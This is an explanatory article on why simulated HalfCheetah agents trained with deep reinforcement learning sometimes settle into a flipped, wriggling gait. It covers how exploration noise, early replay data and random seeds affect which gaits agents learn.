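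Nikishin and colleagues tried their remedy on the DeepMind Control version of HalfCheetah, resetting the agent's networks every 200,000 steps but keeping the replay buffer. Agents without resets already succeeded consistently over ten runs, even with 32 updates per step, and the resets gave no major benefit. Performance dropped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps.

This is evidence against a strong primacy bias on that task, at least as measured by return. It is weaker evidence about posture, which the researchers did not report. The quick recoveries also suggest a limit to the remedy, since an agent whose buffer is full of wriggling might relearn to wriggle from it as quickly as a good runner relearns to run.

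Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues later questioned how much of the damage comes from overfitting. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), they repeated the extreme test on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 steps and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before continuing. The agents could recover, but generally took longer after more updates.

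The critic's predictions had grown absurdly large, even for actions in the stored data. The researchers trace this to overestimated values for actions the agent had not tried, which the optimizer amplified. Rescaling the critic's internal features to a fixed length stopped the growth, and the agent began learning immediately.

This supports one part of the explanation for flipping, that a critic can be badly wrong about actions outside its data. But the errors here were overestimates, while the explanation requires underestimates. An agent that overestimates untried actions has a reason to try them, including torques that might get it off its back. A flipped agent would avoid such actions only if the critic rated them too low, or if it tried them and they earned less.

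### Whether the opening draws decide the outcome

If early experience matters so much, we might expect two runs with the same starting weights and first experience to end up alike. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tested this in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* on five DeepMind Control tasks, not including HalfCheetah, with agents that learned from images. For each task, they made ten combinations of starting weights and initial random experience, and trained two agents from each. All other random draws differed between the two agents.

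The scores of the paired agents were almost uncorrelated. This is evidence against the idea that an agent's starting weights determine whether it scores well, though ten pairs per task are too few to rule out a weak effect. The result is compatible with Irpan's account, in which habits form after learning begins. Later random draws could lead one agent to fall and the other to walk.

Bjorck and colleagues found runs that went wrong early and never recovered, most clearly on a walking task. In those runs, the policy's outputs were so large that nearly every action was at its maximum or minimum. The function that keeps actions between −1 and 1 is almost flat at those extremes, so policy updates became tiny. Normalizing part of the network was an effective remedy, and a combination of fixes cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third of its original value.

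Irpan describes a similar failure on Reacher, a task with a two-part arm. The starting weights produced extreme torques, the arm began to spin rapidly, and the agent never learned to stop it. Extreme torques could also throw a HalfCheetah onto its back. But wriggling steadily takes some coordination, so an agent that has learned to do it has probably not stopped learning altogether.

### Changing the early data on HalfCheetah

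The most direct HalfCheetah evidence comes from *GEP-PG*, in which Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer filled DDPG's replay buffer with varied behaviour before training began. A separate program ignored the reward, chose random targets for the average speed and the lowest position of the head, and searched for simple policies that came close to them. After 50 episodes with random policies and 450 with chosen targets, DDPG started training a new network on the stored steps.

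The researchers ran 20 seeds with each type of exploration noise, with and without the varied data. The table gives the average score of the last ten policies in each run, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Noise during DDPG training | Ordinary start | Start with varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Action noise | 3,596 (1,102) | 4,521 (738) |
| Parameter noise | 4,961 (1,288) | 5,740 (573) |

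The varied data raised the average score and reduced the spread between seeds with both types of noise. The buffer held only the latest million of about two million training steps, so the benefit lasted even after the agents had discarded all the exploratory episodes. One would expect this if early experience helps determine the gait an agent settles into.

The researchers reported returns, not postures, so their results don't show that the varied data prevented flipping. Agents that start with half a million useful steps can improve for many reasons. The choice of head position as a search target is still suggestive, because it would have encouraged both high and low postures. Scores were higher when the stored episodes were more varied, but also when they included better policies, so variety was probably not the only thing that helped.

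The search in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Starting SAC with a larger bonus for random actions, and allowing a wider range of randomness, raised its HalfCheetah score from 6,242 to 7,622. Many other changes resulted in scores of about 1,700 to 1,900. Either a slow flipped gait or a slow upright one could produce scores in that range, and the published notes do not record how those agents moved.

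## How the type of exploration noise affects escape

An agent that starts out flipping onto its back may still learn to run on its feet, and this can depend on how it explores. In the main experiment on this, published in June 2017, Plappert and colleagues compared four ways of exploring on HalfCheetah. Only agents with parameter noise, which perturbs the policy's weights instead of its actions, escaped the flipped gait.

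### The four-way comparison

The researchers trained DDPG agents for one million steps, or 1,000 episodes, under four conditions:

- no exploration noise;
- independent action noise, which adds a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each motor command at every step;
- correlated action noise, also with a standard deviation of 0.2, in which each random number stays close to the previous one;
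- adaptive parameter noise, which changes the weights at the start of each episode and keeps the change until the end.

Every 10,000 steps, the agent was tested over 20 episodes without exploration noise, so the returns reflect what the policy had learned rather than falls caused by random torques during the test.

Agents in the first three conditions quickly settled on flipping over and "wiggling" forward. Agents with parameter noise behaved similarly at first but kept trying other options, soon escaped this behavior, and earned significantly higher returns. Agents flipped even without exploration noise, apparently because an untrained network's torques are arbitrary and each update changes them.

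The paper plots the median return as a curve and gives no exact values for HalfCheetah. OpenAI's *Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017), a blog post about the same work, gives scores of around 3,000 with parameter noise and 1,500 with action noise. These imply average speeds of 3.0 to 3.6 and 1.5 to 2.1 metres per second. According to the post, the agents reached these scores after 20 episodes, or 20,000 steps, which would be remarkably fast for DDPG. The 20 episodes may actually be 20 of the paper's 10,000-step epochs. Either way, the scores come from early in training and don't show how the agents performed by the end.

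It is also unclear how many agents flipped, because Plappert and colleagues describe the gait without counting the agents that used it. They used three seeds for their Atari games and five for tasks with rare rewards, but they don't say how many they used for this experiment. A median can hide exceptions, since it could stay at the level of the flipped agents even if two out of five escaped. The experiment is good evidence that the typical run differed between conditions, but it doesn't give a probability of flipping or escaping.

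### Why changing the weights can help

With independent action noise, the motor commands at step t are

aₜ = π_θ(sₜ) + εₜ, where εₜ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here π_θ is the policy with weights θ, sₜ is the observation, and N(0, σ²I) means that each component of εₜ is an independent, normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With parameter noise, the random numbers go into the weights instead:

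θ̃ = θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I), and aₜ = π_θ̃(sₜ)

The agent draws ε once, at the start of the episode. DDPG can learn from other policies' experience, so it trains the unperturbed policy on data the perturbed one collects.

Suppose an agent flips over because its policy drives the back thigh too hard in the first second, which lasts 20 steps. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the command at some steps and lowers it at others. The average disturbance over that second has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√20, or about 0.045, so the agent usually flips much as before. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) describes the same problem on real robots, where the machinery smooths out rapid changes and successive disturbances may cancel.

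A change to the weights could make the policy push less hard every time the torso is in that position. The agent might then stay on its feet for a whole episode, and the buffer would contain 1,000 steps of upright behavior. Over a million steps, the agent tries about 1,000 perturbed policies, each from an upright start. It only has to find a way to start the episode without ending in a flip, so it doesn't have to discover how to get up.

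Correlated noise also persists, so its failure on HalfCheetah needs another explanation. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) gives settings from a widely used implementation in which each noise value keeps 99.85 percent of the previous one. At that rate, a disturbance fades to 37 percent of its size in about 670 steps. If Plappert and colleagues used similar settings, their correlated noise could push a joint in the same direction for much of an episode.

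Correlated noise would push a joint in the same direction whatever the body was doing. Running requires the legs to respond to the body's position, and a steady push on a joint doesn't change how the policy responds, but parameter noise does. Plappert and colleagues emphasize that the effect of parameter noise depends on the observation, and their result for correlated noise suggests that persistence alone was not enough.

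On other tasks the agent needs a steady push. Hollenstein and colleagues give the example of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Doing nothing is a local optimum there, because using the motor reduces the reward. Untrained agents had almost the same returns with independent noise (−30.2) as with correlated noise (−30.4). After training with DDPG, TD3 or SAC, only the agents with correlated noise solved the task.

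### How the algorithm sets the size of the perturbation

It is hard to know in advance how much to change a network's weights. A small change may have no visible effect, while a large one may destroy the policy, and the right size shifts as the network learns. Plappert and colleagues addressed this by using layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer so that one size of perturbation suits all layers, and by adjusting the perturbation size σ during training according to its effect on the actions.

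For DDPG, they measured the distance between the original policy π and the perturbed policy π̃ as

d(π, π̃) = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ E_s( (π(s)ᵢ − π̃(s)ᵢ)² ) ]

N is the number of motor commands, which is six for HalfCheetah, and i runs over them. E_s is an average over a batch of observations from the replay buffer. The distance is therefore the typical difference between the two policies' commands. At regular intervals, the algorithm updates the scale:

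- if d(π, π̃) < δ, it multiplies σ by 1.01;
- otherwise, it divides σ by 1.01.

The researchers set the threshold δ to 0.2, the standard deviation of their action noise. Independent action noise of that size produces a distance of exactly 0.2 by this measure, so parameter noise disturbed the commands about as much as action noise did. Larger disturbances therefore probably don't explain why agents with parameter noise escaped.

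The match holds only on average over the observations in the buffer. If those observations come mostly from an agent on its back, the rule sets the size of the disturbance for that posture. The same change in weights could have a larger or smaller effect in the first upright steps of an episode, when the size of the effect matters most for avoiding a flip.

Karino, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise*, tried to choose the direction of the perturbation as well as its size. Their method favours directions that led to high returns in the last ten episodes. How strongly it does so depends on

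α = exp(−10 × (J_max − J_min) / J_max)

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest returns in those episodes. When α is near 1, the method perturbs the weights equally in all directions. When α is near 0, it concentrates on the directions that have worked.

If a flipped agent's returns ranged from 1,600 to 1,700, α would be about 0.56, and over half of the noise variance would come from the undirected part. If one perturbation worked much better and the range widened to 1,000 to 1,700, α would fall to 0.02. Karino and colleagues argue that this could help agents leave local optima, where returns tend to be similar. They also acknowledge that favouring locally successful directions could trap an agent.

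On ordinary Gym tasks, with five seeds each, Karino and colleagues' method did about as well as the original parameter noise. It did better overall, with ten seeds, on a HalfCheetah task that gives no reward until the body has travelled five metres. On a similar task, Plappert and colleagues' DDPG agents had found the reward but never learned a successful policy. Parameter noise may therefore help an agent leave the flipped gait only when small improvements also raise the reward, as they do in the standard task. Karino and colleagues stopped training early for lack of time and did not report the agents' posture.

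### Other comparisons of noise types

Besides filling the replay buffer in advance, *GEP-PG* repeated the comparison of noise types on HalfCheetah, with 20 seeds per condition. Parameter noise raised the final score by about 1,360 points over correlated action noise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 641 to 2,120. Agents without noise did about as well as those with action noise, as in the original experiment.

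Scores still varied widely between seeds with parameter noise, slightly more than with action noise. This may be because some agents escaped a poor gait while others remained stuck, but agents that all ran upright could also differ this much in speed.

Raffin and colleagues got a different result with SAC in the PyBullet simulator, running ten seeds per condition for a million steps. They also tested state-dependent noise, which is a function of what the policy computes from the observation. The agent redraws this function every 8 steps, every 64 steps or once per episode, so the method lies between action noise and parameter noise.

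| Type of noise | DDPG in MuJoCo (*GEP-PG*) | SAC in PyBullet (Raffin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | About the same as correlated | 2,562 |
| Independent | Not tested | 2,994 |
| Correlated | 3,596 | 2,692 |
| Parameter | 4,961 | 2,834 |
| State-dependent, redrawn every 8 steps | Not tested | 2,850 |
| State-dependent, redrawn every 64 steps | Not tested | 2,970 |
| State-dependent, redrawn each episode | Not tested | 2,741 |

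The two columns are not comparable because they use different simulators. In the PyBullet column, parameter noise scored 160 points less than independent noise. The standard error of that difference is about 104 points, so the two may be equally good, but parameter noise showed no sign of the large advantage it gave DDPG agents in MuJoCo. Longer-lasting disturbances did not clearly help either. State-dependent noise scored lowest when the agent kept the same function for a whole episode, and Raffin and colleagues argue that this limits exploration when episodes are long.

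These results could mean that parameter noise helps DDPG more than SAC, or that agents in PyBullet seldom flip and so have little to escape from. The researchers reported returns and the smoothness of the commands but not posture, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment is a reason not to expect parameter noise to raise scores on every version of HalfCheetah, but it isn't direct evidence against Plappert and colleagues' account of the escape. They had also warned that parameter noise wouldn't always improve exploration.

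### Exploring before training starts

Parameter noise still explores around the current policy. If that policy flips the agent onto its back, many of its perturbed versions will too. *GEP-PG* avoids this by running a separate search for varied behaviour before DDPG starts.

The search uses simple policies with 72 weights, compared with 5,248 in DDPG's network. Each policy turns the angles and speeds of the six leg joints into six torques. It doesn't receive the torso's pitch, so it has no direct measure of whether the body is upside down. The search repeatedly picks a random target speed and head position, finds the earlier policy that came closest, slightly perturbs its weights, and stores the result even if it misses the target.

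The search's best policies averaged only 2,140. DDPG agents that started with the stored episodes did far better, so they were not just copying a good gait from the buffer. Their best policies during training averaged 5,033 with action noise and 6,118 with parameter noise, compared with 3,943 and 5,445 without the stored episodes.

The researchers also filled the buffer with 500 episodes from either random policies or an untrained DDPG network with parameter noise. Neither seemed to harm later training, and both reduced variation between seeds, but the deliberate search gave higher final scores. About 100 episodes of searching were enough, and increasing the number to 600 made little difference.

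A shorter random phase can help too. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a HalfCheetah study, with 30 seeds per condition, in which SAC and DDPG both improved significantly when the agent chose its first 10,000 actions (ten episodes) uniformly at random.

During those ten episodes, the agent may discover falling, as in Irpan's account, but it keeps moving at random however much reward the fall brought. The buffer therefore doesn't yet fill up with repeats of the same fall. This could delay the habit long enough for the critic to learn about other movements. The study measured returns, not gaits, so it doesn't show whether fewer agents flipped.

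### Falls near the top speed

Exploration noise can also knock over an agent that already runs well. *GEP-PG* describes HalfCheetah as having a "gradient cliff" and reports from experience that a cheetah running too fast might fall, which makes its performance drop suddenly close to the optimum. Speeding up is rewarded until the fall, so small improvements can lead an agent to the edge of this cliff.

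An agent stuck on its back needs to try something very different, whereas a fast runner needs to avoid even small mistakes, so the same amount of noise may be too little for the stuck agent and too much for the runner. *GEP-PG* explains one of its results by suggesting that noise causes more falls on HalfCheetah. Starting with twice as much correlated noise and reducing it to zero over the run did not significantly change the final score.

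Hollenstein and colleagues studied this trade-off on six tasks, including the PyBullet HalfCheetah, with noise scales from 0.1 to 1.7. Larger noise usually led agents to visit a wider range of states, but on most tasks, agents that visited more states performed worse. Reducing the noise during training generally improved performance and made results more similar across seeds. Increasing action noise alone is therefore an unreliable way to help agents escape a poor gait.

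Too little noise can also hurt training. *Proximal Policy Optimization via Enhanced Exploration Efficiency* (2020) reports that, among PPO agents trained on HalfCheetah-v2 with several initial noise levels, those with less noise did better for about the first 13 percent of training but then settled too early on a worse policy. An agent that found the flipped gait early and never left it would produce this kind of learning curve, but so would one that settled on a slow upright gait.

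### SAC and more recent methods

SAC rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, but it normally draws its random numbers afresh at every step, as independent action noise does. Unlike that noise, SAC lets the agent vary how much randomness it uses in each situation and gives it a reason to prefer situations where many actions work well. Neither feature guarantees that an agent will try a consistently different way of moving.

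Judging by returns, SAC's bonus for randomness does not seem to give it a large or reliable advantage on HalfCheetah. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, DDPG with well-chosen settings and ordinary independent noise was competitive with SAC, and probably better, when neither had a random opening phase. The automated search in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (August 2026) found settings that gave returns of 7,622 for SAC and 7,487 for TD3, which has no such bonus.

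SAC's results also vary a great deal between runs. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) reports a failure to reproduce the published SAC score on HalfCheetah-v2, even with the official code, which matched the published scores on other tasks. The paper attributes this to high variance, which SAC's creators confirmed. A mixture of flipped and upright runs could produce such variance, but so could differences in speed among upright runners.

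Researchers have continued to account for flips in their experiments. In 2022, *When to Ask for Help* introduced a modified HalfCheetah where agents can request a reset after landing on their backs. That task multiplies the motor commands by five, which probably makes flips more common than in the standard version, so it is weak evidence of how often SAC flips under ordinary conditions.

A flipped gait is also easy to miss in recent work. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (February 2026) trained 11 SAC agents and 10 PPO agents on HalfCheetah-v4, then excluded five from part of its analysis because their returns were too unstable. This check would have kept an agent that wriggled steadily on its back and might have excluded an upright runner that sometimes fell.

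## The range of gaits that separate training runs produce

HalfCheetah agents that stay off their backs move in different ways. Researchers have described agents that run with the head low, run with the head high, crawl, run backward or turn somersaults. Most of this variety came from changing the reward or the training method, and much less came from changing only the random seed.

### Local optima and alternative solutions

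When two runs of the same program end in different gaits, one may be stuck in a local optimum, or both may have found good ways to move. Heess and colleagues (2017) drew this distinction in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* for a simulated humanoid. They trained it to move forward over hurdles, gaps and uneven ground, using a version of PPO that runs on many machines. Its behaviour varied significantly between seeds even when the settings were identical. Some of the differences came with slower learning or a lower final score, which suggested a local optimum, while the rest suggested alternative solutions.

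The researchers gave no scores or counts for the humanoid's gaits, so the distinction is a way to classify cases, not a measured result. It is easy to apply to HalfCheetah, where return is nearly the same as average speed. In Plappert and colleagues' experiments, the flipped agents earned clearly lower returns than the agents that escaped, so the flipped gait looks like a local optimum.

Heess and colleagues also trained a planar walker, which is much closer to HalfCheetah because it has two legs and six driven joints and can't leave the vertical plane. Its skills emerged reliably across seeds. This may be because its reward, unlike HalfCheetah's, penalized torso heights and angles outside a permitted range. The obstacles may also have helped. The researchers argue that varied terrain increases the performance gap between robust solutions and peculiar ones, and an agent wriggling on its back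 would presumably do badly at hurdles. They did not test which of these made the walker consistent.

If every training run gets stuck in the same gait, the scores will be similar, and comparing seeds will not reveal the problem.

### PPO runs that all kept the head down

In *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (2020), Sun, Peng and colleagues trained ten PPO agents on HalfCheetah-v3 with different seeds, for three million steps each. The agents always ran with the head down.

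The researchers then trained ten more agents with a method called IPD (interior policy differentiation), which forces each new agent to behave differently from all the earlier ones. It measures the novelty of a policy π as

U(π) = minⱼ E_s |π(s) − πⱼ(s)|

Here πⱼ is one of the earlier policies, and |π(s) − πⱼ(s)| is the sum of the differences between the two policies' six motor commands in state s. E_s averages over the states the new agent visits. The minimum selects the earlier policy the new one most resembles.

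IPD ends the episode if a running average of the agent's novelty falls below a threshold, after a grace period at the start (20 steps, for example). It adds no novelty bonus to the reward. The threshold was the average difference between the PPO agents. An agent that copies an old gait therefore loses the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode, much as a Hopper does when it falls. Each new agent had to differ from the ten PPO agents and from every new agent trained before it.

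Some IPD agents ran with the head down, some with the head up, and some in a way the researchers call "forward", apparently with the torso more level. The IPD agents also ran faster. The table compares the two methods on three bodies, with the standard deviation across ten policies in brackets.

| Task | Typical PPO gait | PPO score | IPD gait | IPD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One long jump, then a fall | 1,292 (650) | Repeated jumps | 2,536 (557) |
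| Walker2D | Hopping on one leg | 2,196 (200) | Stepping with both legs | 2,282 (206) |
| HalfCheetah | Running with the head down | 1,127 (308) | Head down, head up or "forward" | 1,875 (533) |

On Walker2D, hopping and stepping scored almost the same, so they look like alternative solutions. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the new gaits scored much higher, and Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO had been getting stuck in suboptimal behaviour. Comparing the ten PPO seeds would not have shown this, because they all moved the same way.

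It is less clear that posture caused the difference on HalfCheetah, because the paper does not give scores by posture and one of the faster IPD agents also ran with its head down. Forcing agents to be different did not by itself produce high scores. An older method that pushes for novelty throughout training scored 887, and one that adds novelty to the reward scored 1,091. Raising IPD's threshold too far also lowered its scores.

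All of these agents were slow. A return of 1,127 implies an average speed of 1.1 to 1.7 metres per second, and 1,875 implies 1.9 to 2.5. The agent that Yasui and colleagues trained with TD3 averaged at least 9.7 metres per second. The head-up and level gaits may therefore also be better local optima.

The meaning of "head-downward" is also somewhat uncertain. Sun and colleagues judged posture from a series of drawn frames and reported no pitch angles. They probably mean an agent on its feet with its nose tipped towards the ground, since they contrast it with head-up running. But the head sticks up above the torso, so it also points down when the cheetah is lying on its back.

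### Policies that differ without looking different

The same experiment shows that different seeds can produce similar behavior. Sun and colleagues also trained five PPO agents in a simple square maze with a reward on each side, worth 10 on the left, 5 at the top and bottom, and 1 on the right. The agents took very similar routes despite their different seeds. On HalfCheetah, the PPO agents' motor commands differed enough to set a threshold for novelty, but they all held their heads the same way.

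RSPO, a method that trains policies one after another, produced a similar contrast. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) compared it with several other methods for finding varied policies on HalfCheetah, using sets of five policies and three seeds. The RSPO agents moved in visibly different ways, while the other methods often settled on very similar behaviour despite diversity scores above zero.

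Such scores compare numbers that describe the policies, and two policies can differ in many small ways while producing the same gait. A slight change could also produce a very different gait, for example if it occurs in the first second of an episode and decides whether the cheetah spends the other 49 seconds on its back. That change might barely affect a measure that averages over many states, though the measure would reflect differences in the movement that followed.

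### Gaits that follow a change in the body or the ground

Changing the physics during training can also change the gait. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the Roboschool cheetah under three conditions. The body was always the same in one condition, while in the other two the simulator drew new values for three properties at the start of each episode.

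| Property | Fixed condition | Random condition | Extreme condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power (multiplier) | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 0.7, or 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

Agents trained on the fixed body ran with a fairly flat torso. Agents trained under the random and extreme conditions leaned forward, and harsher conditions tended to produce a stiffer gait with a short, twitching stride. The researchers saw this with both PPO and A2C, which are on-policy algorithms. They suggest that the new gait protects against surprises such as a sudden leap when the motors are unusually strong. Some forward-leaning agents fell on their faces and recovered.

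The shorter stride made the agents slower, but they had trained on a harder task, in which a fast, long stride could end in a fall. Their gait would look like a local optimum if judged by speed alone. Packer and colleagues mainly scored agents by whether they walked 20 metres, which PPO agents did in 96.6 percent of episodes with training and testing on the fixed body, and in 95.0 percent with both in the random condition. Whether the forward-leaning gait counts as worse therefore depends on the score used.

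Twenty metres is also an easy threshold. On the Gym cheetah, covering that distance would earn only 400 points, and an agent could do it on its back.

The gait descriptions come from videos of a single run of the experiment, and they compare training conditions, not seeds. The Roboschool reward also includes a collision penalty. The forward lean may resemble the head-down running that Sun and colleagues saw, but neither paper gives the torso angles needed to check.

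### Gaits chosen through the reward

A more direct way to get a particular gait is to reward it. To collect recordings of HalfCheetah moving in several styles, *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) trained SAC agents with a reward that follows a bell curve centered on a chosen torso height, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A target height of 0.5 produced crawling, 0.6 produced what the paper calls normal running, and 0.7 produced "upright running".

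These targets are far enough apart to separate the styles. If the curve has the usual Gaussian shape, an agent that runs at a height of 0.6 when the target is 0.5 earns exp(−0.1² / (2 × 0.04²)), or about 4 percent, of the maximum height reward.

"Upright" here means that the torso is high off the ground, so a normal runner in this scheme is also on its feet. A test for flipping must use pitch rather than height, because a crawling cheetah and one on its back can both have a low torso. The dataset also has separate labels for torso angle, speed and the height of each foot.

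A reward can also leave the choice of gait open. *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) describes training a four-legged body to move at a target speed. The body consistently learned to trot at 2 metres per second, but at 7 metres per second it learned either to trot or to gallop, depending on the seed.

This is one of the clearest cases of the seed determining which of two recognizable gaits an agent learns, though the body is much heavier than HalfCheetah's and moves in three dimensions. If both gaits reach the target speed, neither has much of an advantage, and they would count as alternative solutions. HalfCheetah's standard reward has no target speed, so a faster gait always earns more reward and two gaits are less likely to tie.

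### Forward and backward running under random rewards

Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, give an example of two distinct modes on HalfCheetah itself, but with a very different reward. They trained a single policy to respond to 64 different labels, which they call contexts. For each context c, the reward at every step was

r = v_c · s

where s is the state and v_c is a random vector of length 1 that stays the same for that context. Each component of v_c gives a random weight to one feature of the state, such as a joint angle or a speed.

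Across all three seeds combined, the agents reached a reasonable range of final positions. Within each seed, though, the distribution was nearly bimodal, with the cheetah running forward at one speed in some contexts and backward at another speed in others.

The weight on horizontal speed may explain this. Horizontal speed can stay high in one direction for a whole episode, while leg angles stay within narrow limits and the joints' speeds largely cancel out as the legs swing back and forth. A positive weight would then favour running right and a negative one running left.

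The two peaks are not evidence that standard training has two modes, because they came from different contexts in the same run and the standard reward is only for moving right. They also don't show posture, because the researchers measured only the cheetah's final horizontal position.

Some of the agents may have been tumbling. If the state includes the unwrapped pitch, as the Gym observation does, each somersault changes the reward for the rest of the episode. With 17 features, a typical weight is about 0.24. At that weight, three somersaults in the direction that increases the reward would add about 4.5 at every later step, while running at 5 metres per second would add 1.2. Achiam and colleagues do not mention tumbling under this reward, and an agent would have to discover somersaults before they could increase its reward.

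### Flips without a task reward

The random rewards served as a comparison for skill discovery, in which an agent learns varied behaviour without a task. In a common version, the agent receives a context at the start of each episode, and a second network predicts the context from how the body moves. The agent earns reward when the prediction is correct, so it learns to move in a recognizably different way for each context.

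*Diversity is All You Need* (2018) introduced a method of this kind. On HalfCheetah, its skills included running forward and backward at various speeds, doing flips and falling over. Achiam and colleagues later compared three such methods on the same body, with 64 contexts and three seeds for each. All three found gaits that varied in speed and direction, a wider range than the random rewards had produced within a single seed. Results were more consistent between seeds when training started with a few contexts and gradually added more.

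The forward flips and triple backflips in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* came from a related method, which rewards the agent for being able to reach many different final states. The method has no fixed list of skills, and new behaviour kept appearing as training went on. The agent could choose among only five torque levels per motor, so a triple backflip does not require fine control. The catalogue of its movements is based on video frames, and a question mark beside a flip means it is unknown whether the cheetah landed on its feet or its back.

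Jumping also seems easy to discover. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021), a cheetah without a task reward learned to run forward, then backward, and then to jump in various ways.

These experiments are weak evidence about how often ordinary agents flip, because skill discovery rewards unusual movement whether or not the agent travels any distance.

Repeated somersaults could also earn the standard reward. A cheetah that turned over once every two seconds and gained two metres each time would average 1 metre per second, which is better than standing still. Forward somersaults would suit this better than backflips, because a cheetah rolling nose first turns the same way as a wheel rolling forward. In a backflip, it would have to leap forward against its spin. None of the studies here describes an agent that settled on somersaults under the standard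 reward.

### What is known about each gait

The gaits differ in how researchers obtained them and in how well they documented them.

| Gait | Reward or method | Evidence for the posture | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped wriggling | Standard reward | Irpan's video; description by Plappert and colleagues | Local optimum |
| Head-down running | Standard reward, PPO | Drawn frames | Probably a local optimum |
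| Head-up or level running | Standard reward, with IPD | Drawn frames | Better than the PPO runs, but still slow |
| Forward-leaning, short stride | Roboschool reward, varied physics | Videos of one run | Slower but sturdier |
| Crawling | Reward for a torso height of 0.5 | Target height | No comparison on the standard reward |
| Running with a high torso | Reward for a torso height of 0.7 | Target height | No comparison on the standard reward |
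| Backward running | Random rewards or skill discovery | Mostly final position | Negative on the standard reward |
| Somersaults | Skill discovery | Video frames | No comparison on the standard reward |

Frames and short videos can miss part of a gait. Yasui and colleagues found that their agent could switch between different movements at certain phases of the running cycle, depending on details of its state. One policy may therefore look different from one stride to the next, and two similar agents could appear to have separate gaits in a few frames.

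None of these studies reports the share of standard training runs that end in the flipped gait, and neither do Plappert and colleagues or Irpan. Sun and colleagues come closest to a count, stating that their PPO agents always ran with the head down. If that covers all ten agents and all of them ran on their feet, none flipped. Even then, the true share for that version of PPO could be as high as about 26 percent, because at that rate ten agents would all avoid flipping about one time in twenty. The result would also be weak evidence about DDPG or NAF, the algorithms with which researchers reported the flipped gait.

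## What studies of random seeds measured on HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah was one of the first tasks on which researchers measured how much the random seed changes training results. They found that the same program, run with different seeds, could end with very different returns. None of the studies reports the cheetah's posture, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from agents that run on their backs.

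### Ten runs in two groups

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested TRPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They first varied settings such as the network size and the learning rate, averaging five runs each time. Some published code included a search for the best seed, and the team wanted to know whether the choice of seeds alone could make an algorithm look better or worse. They then trained ten agents with the best settings, changing only the seed, and randomly divided them into two groups of five.

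For TRPO, the average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly on HalfCheetah (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016) but not on Hopper (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). DDPG's results were also unstable on both tasks, though the paper gives no test statistics for them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) is the better-known account of this result. It also describes ten TRPO runs on HalfCheetah, split into two groups of five, and its t and p values match the earlier ones to four decimal places. The two papers share several authors and the same TRPO code. They almost certainly describe the same experiment, so the second does not replicate the first.

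The p-value of 0.0016 probably overstates the evidence. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only one puts the five best runs together. Even that split would occur by chance 0.8 percent of the time, which is five times the p-value. The published values are averages of tests across all of training, and successive points on a learning curve are not independent evidence because they come from the same ten agents. The experiment does show that two five-run averages of the same program can look like two different algorithms, but a single split can't show how often this happens.

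### Differences between algorithms and between programs

Henderson and colleagues also compared four algorithms on HalfCheetah, running each with five seeds. One was ACKTR, an on-policy method that scales its updates using an approximation of the objective's curvature. They calculated confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples from the observed results.

| Algorithm | Mean return | 95 percent interval |
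|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 | 3,664 to 6,574 |
| ACKTR | 3,889 | 2,288 to 5,132 |
| PPO | 3,043 | 1,920 to 4,166 |
| TRPO | 1,255 | 1,000 to 1,465 |

With intervals this wide, five seeds can miss a large improvement. The researchers multiplied each algorithm's results by 1.25 and simulated comparisons between the original and improved results. For DDPG on HalfCheetah, none of the comparisons detected the improvement. For PPO, about 10 percent detected it, while 28 percent showed the original results as significantly better.

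The choice of program mattered at least as much as the seed. With the same network size, TRPO averaged 1,939 in its creators' original code, 834 in rllab and 205 in OpenAI's Baselines library. DDPG averaged 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 in three programs. The 4,198 is itself hard to interpret, because the same code with nominally the same settings averaged 5,037 in the comparison of algorithms. If somebody measured how often agents flip, the result might therefore apply to only one program.

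The DDPG scores are relevant to the flipped gait because Henderson and colleagues used the code that Plappert and colleagues had released, with correlated action noise at the same scale of 0.2. In Plappert and colleagues' experiment, agents with that noise settled on wriggling upside down, and OpenAI's blog post gives the score with action noise as around 1,500. Henderson and colleagues' agents averaged far more, at 4,198, but they trained for two million steps instead of one million and used a discount factor of 0.995, which gives more weight to the long-term benefit of running. Most of them may have escaped the flipped gait, or they may have learned to move quickly on their backs.

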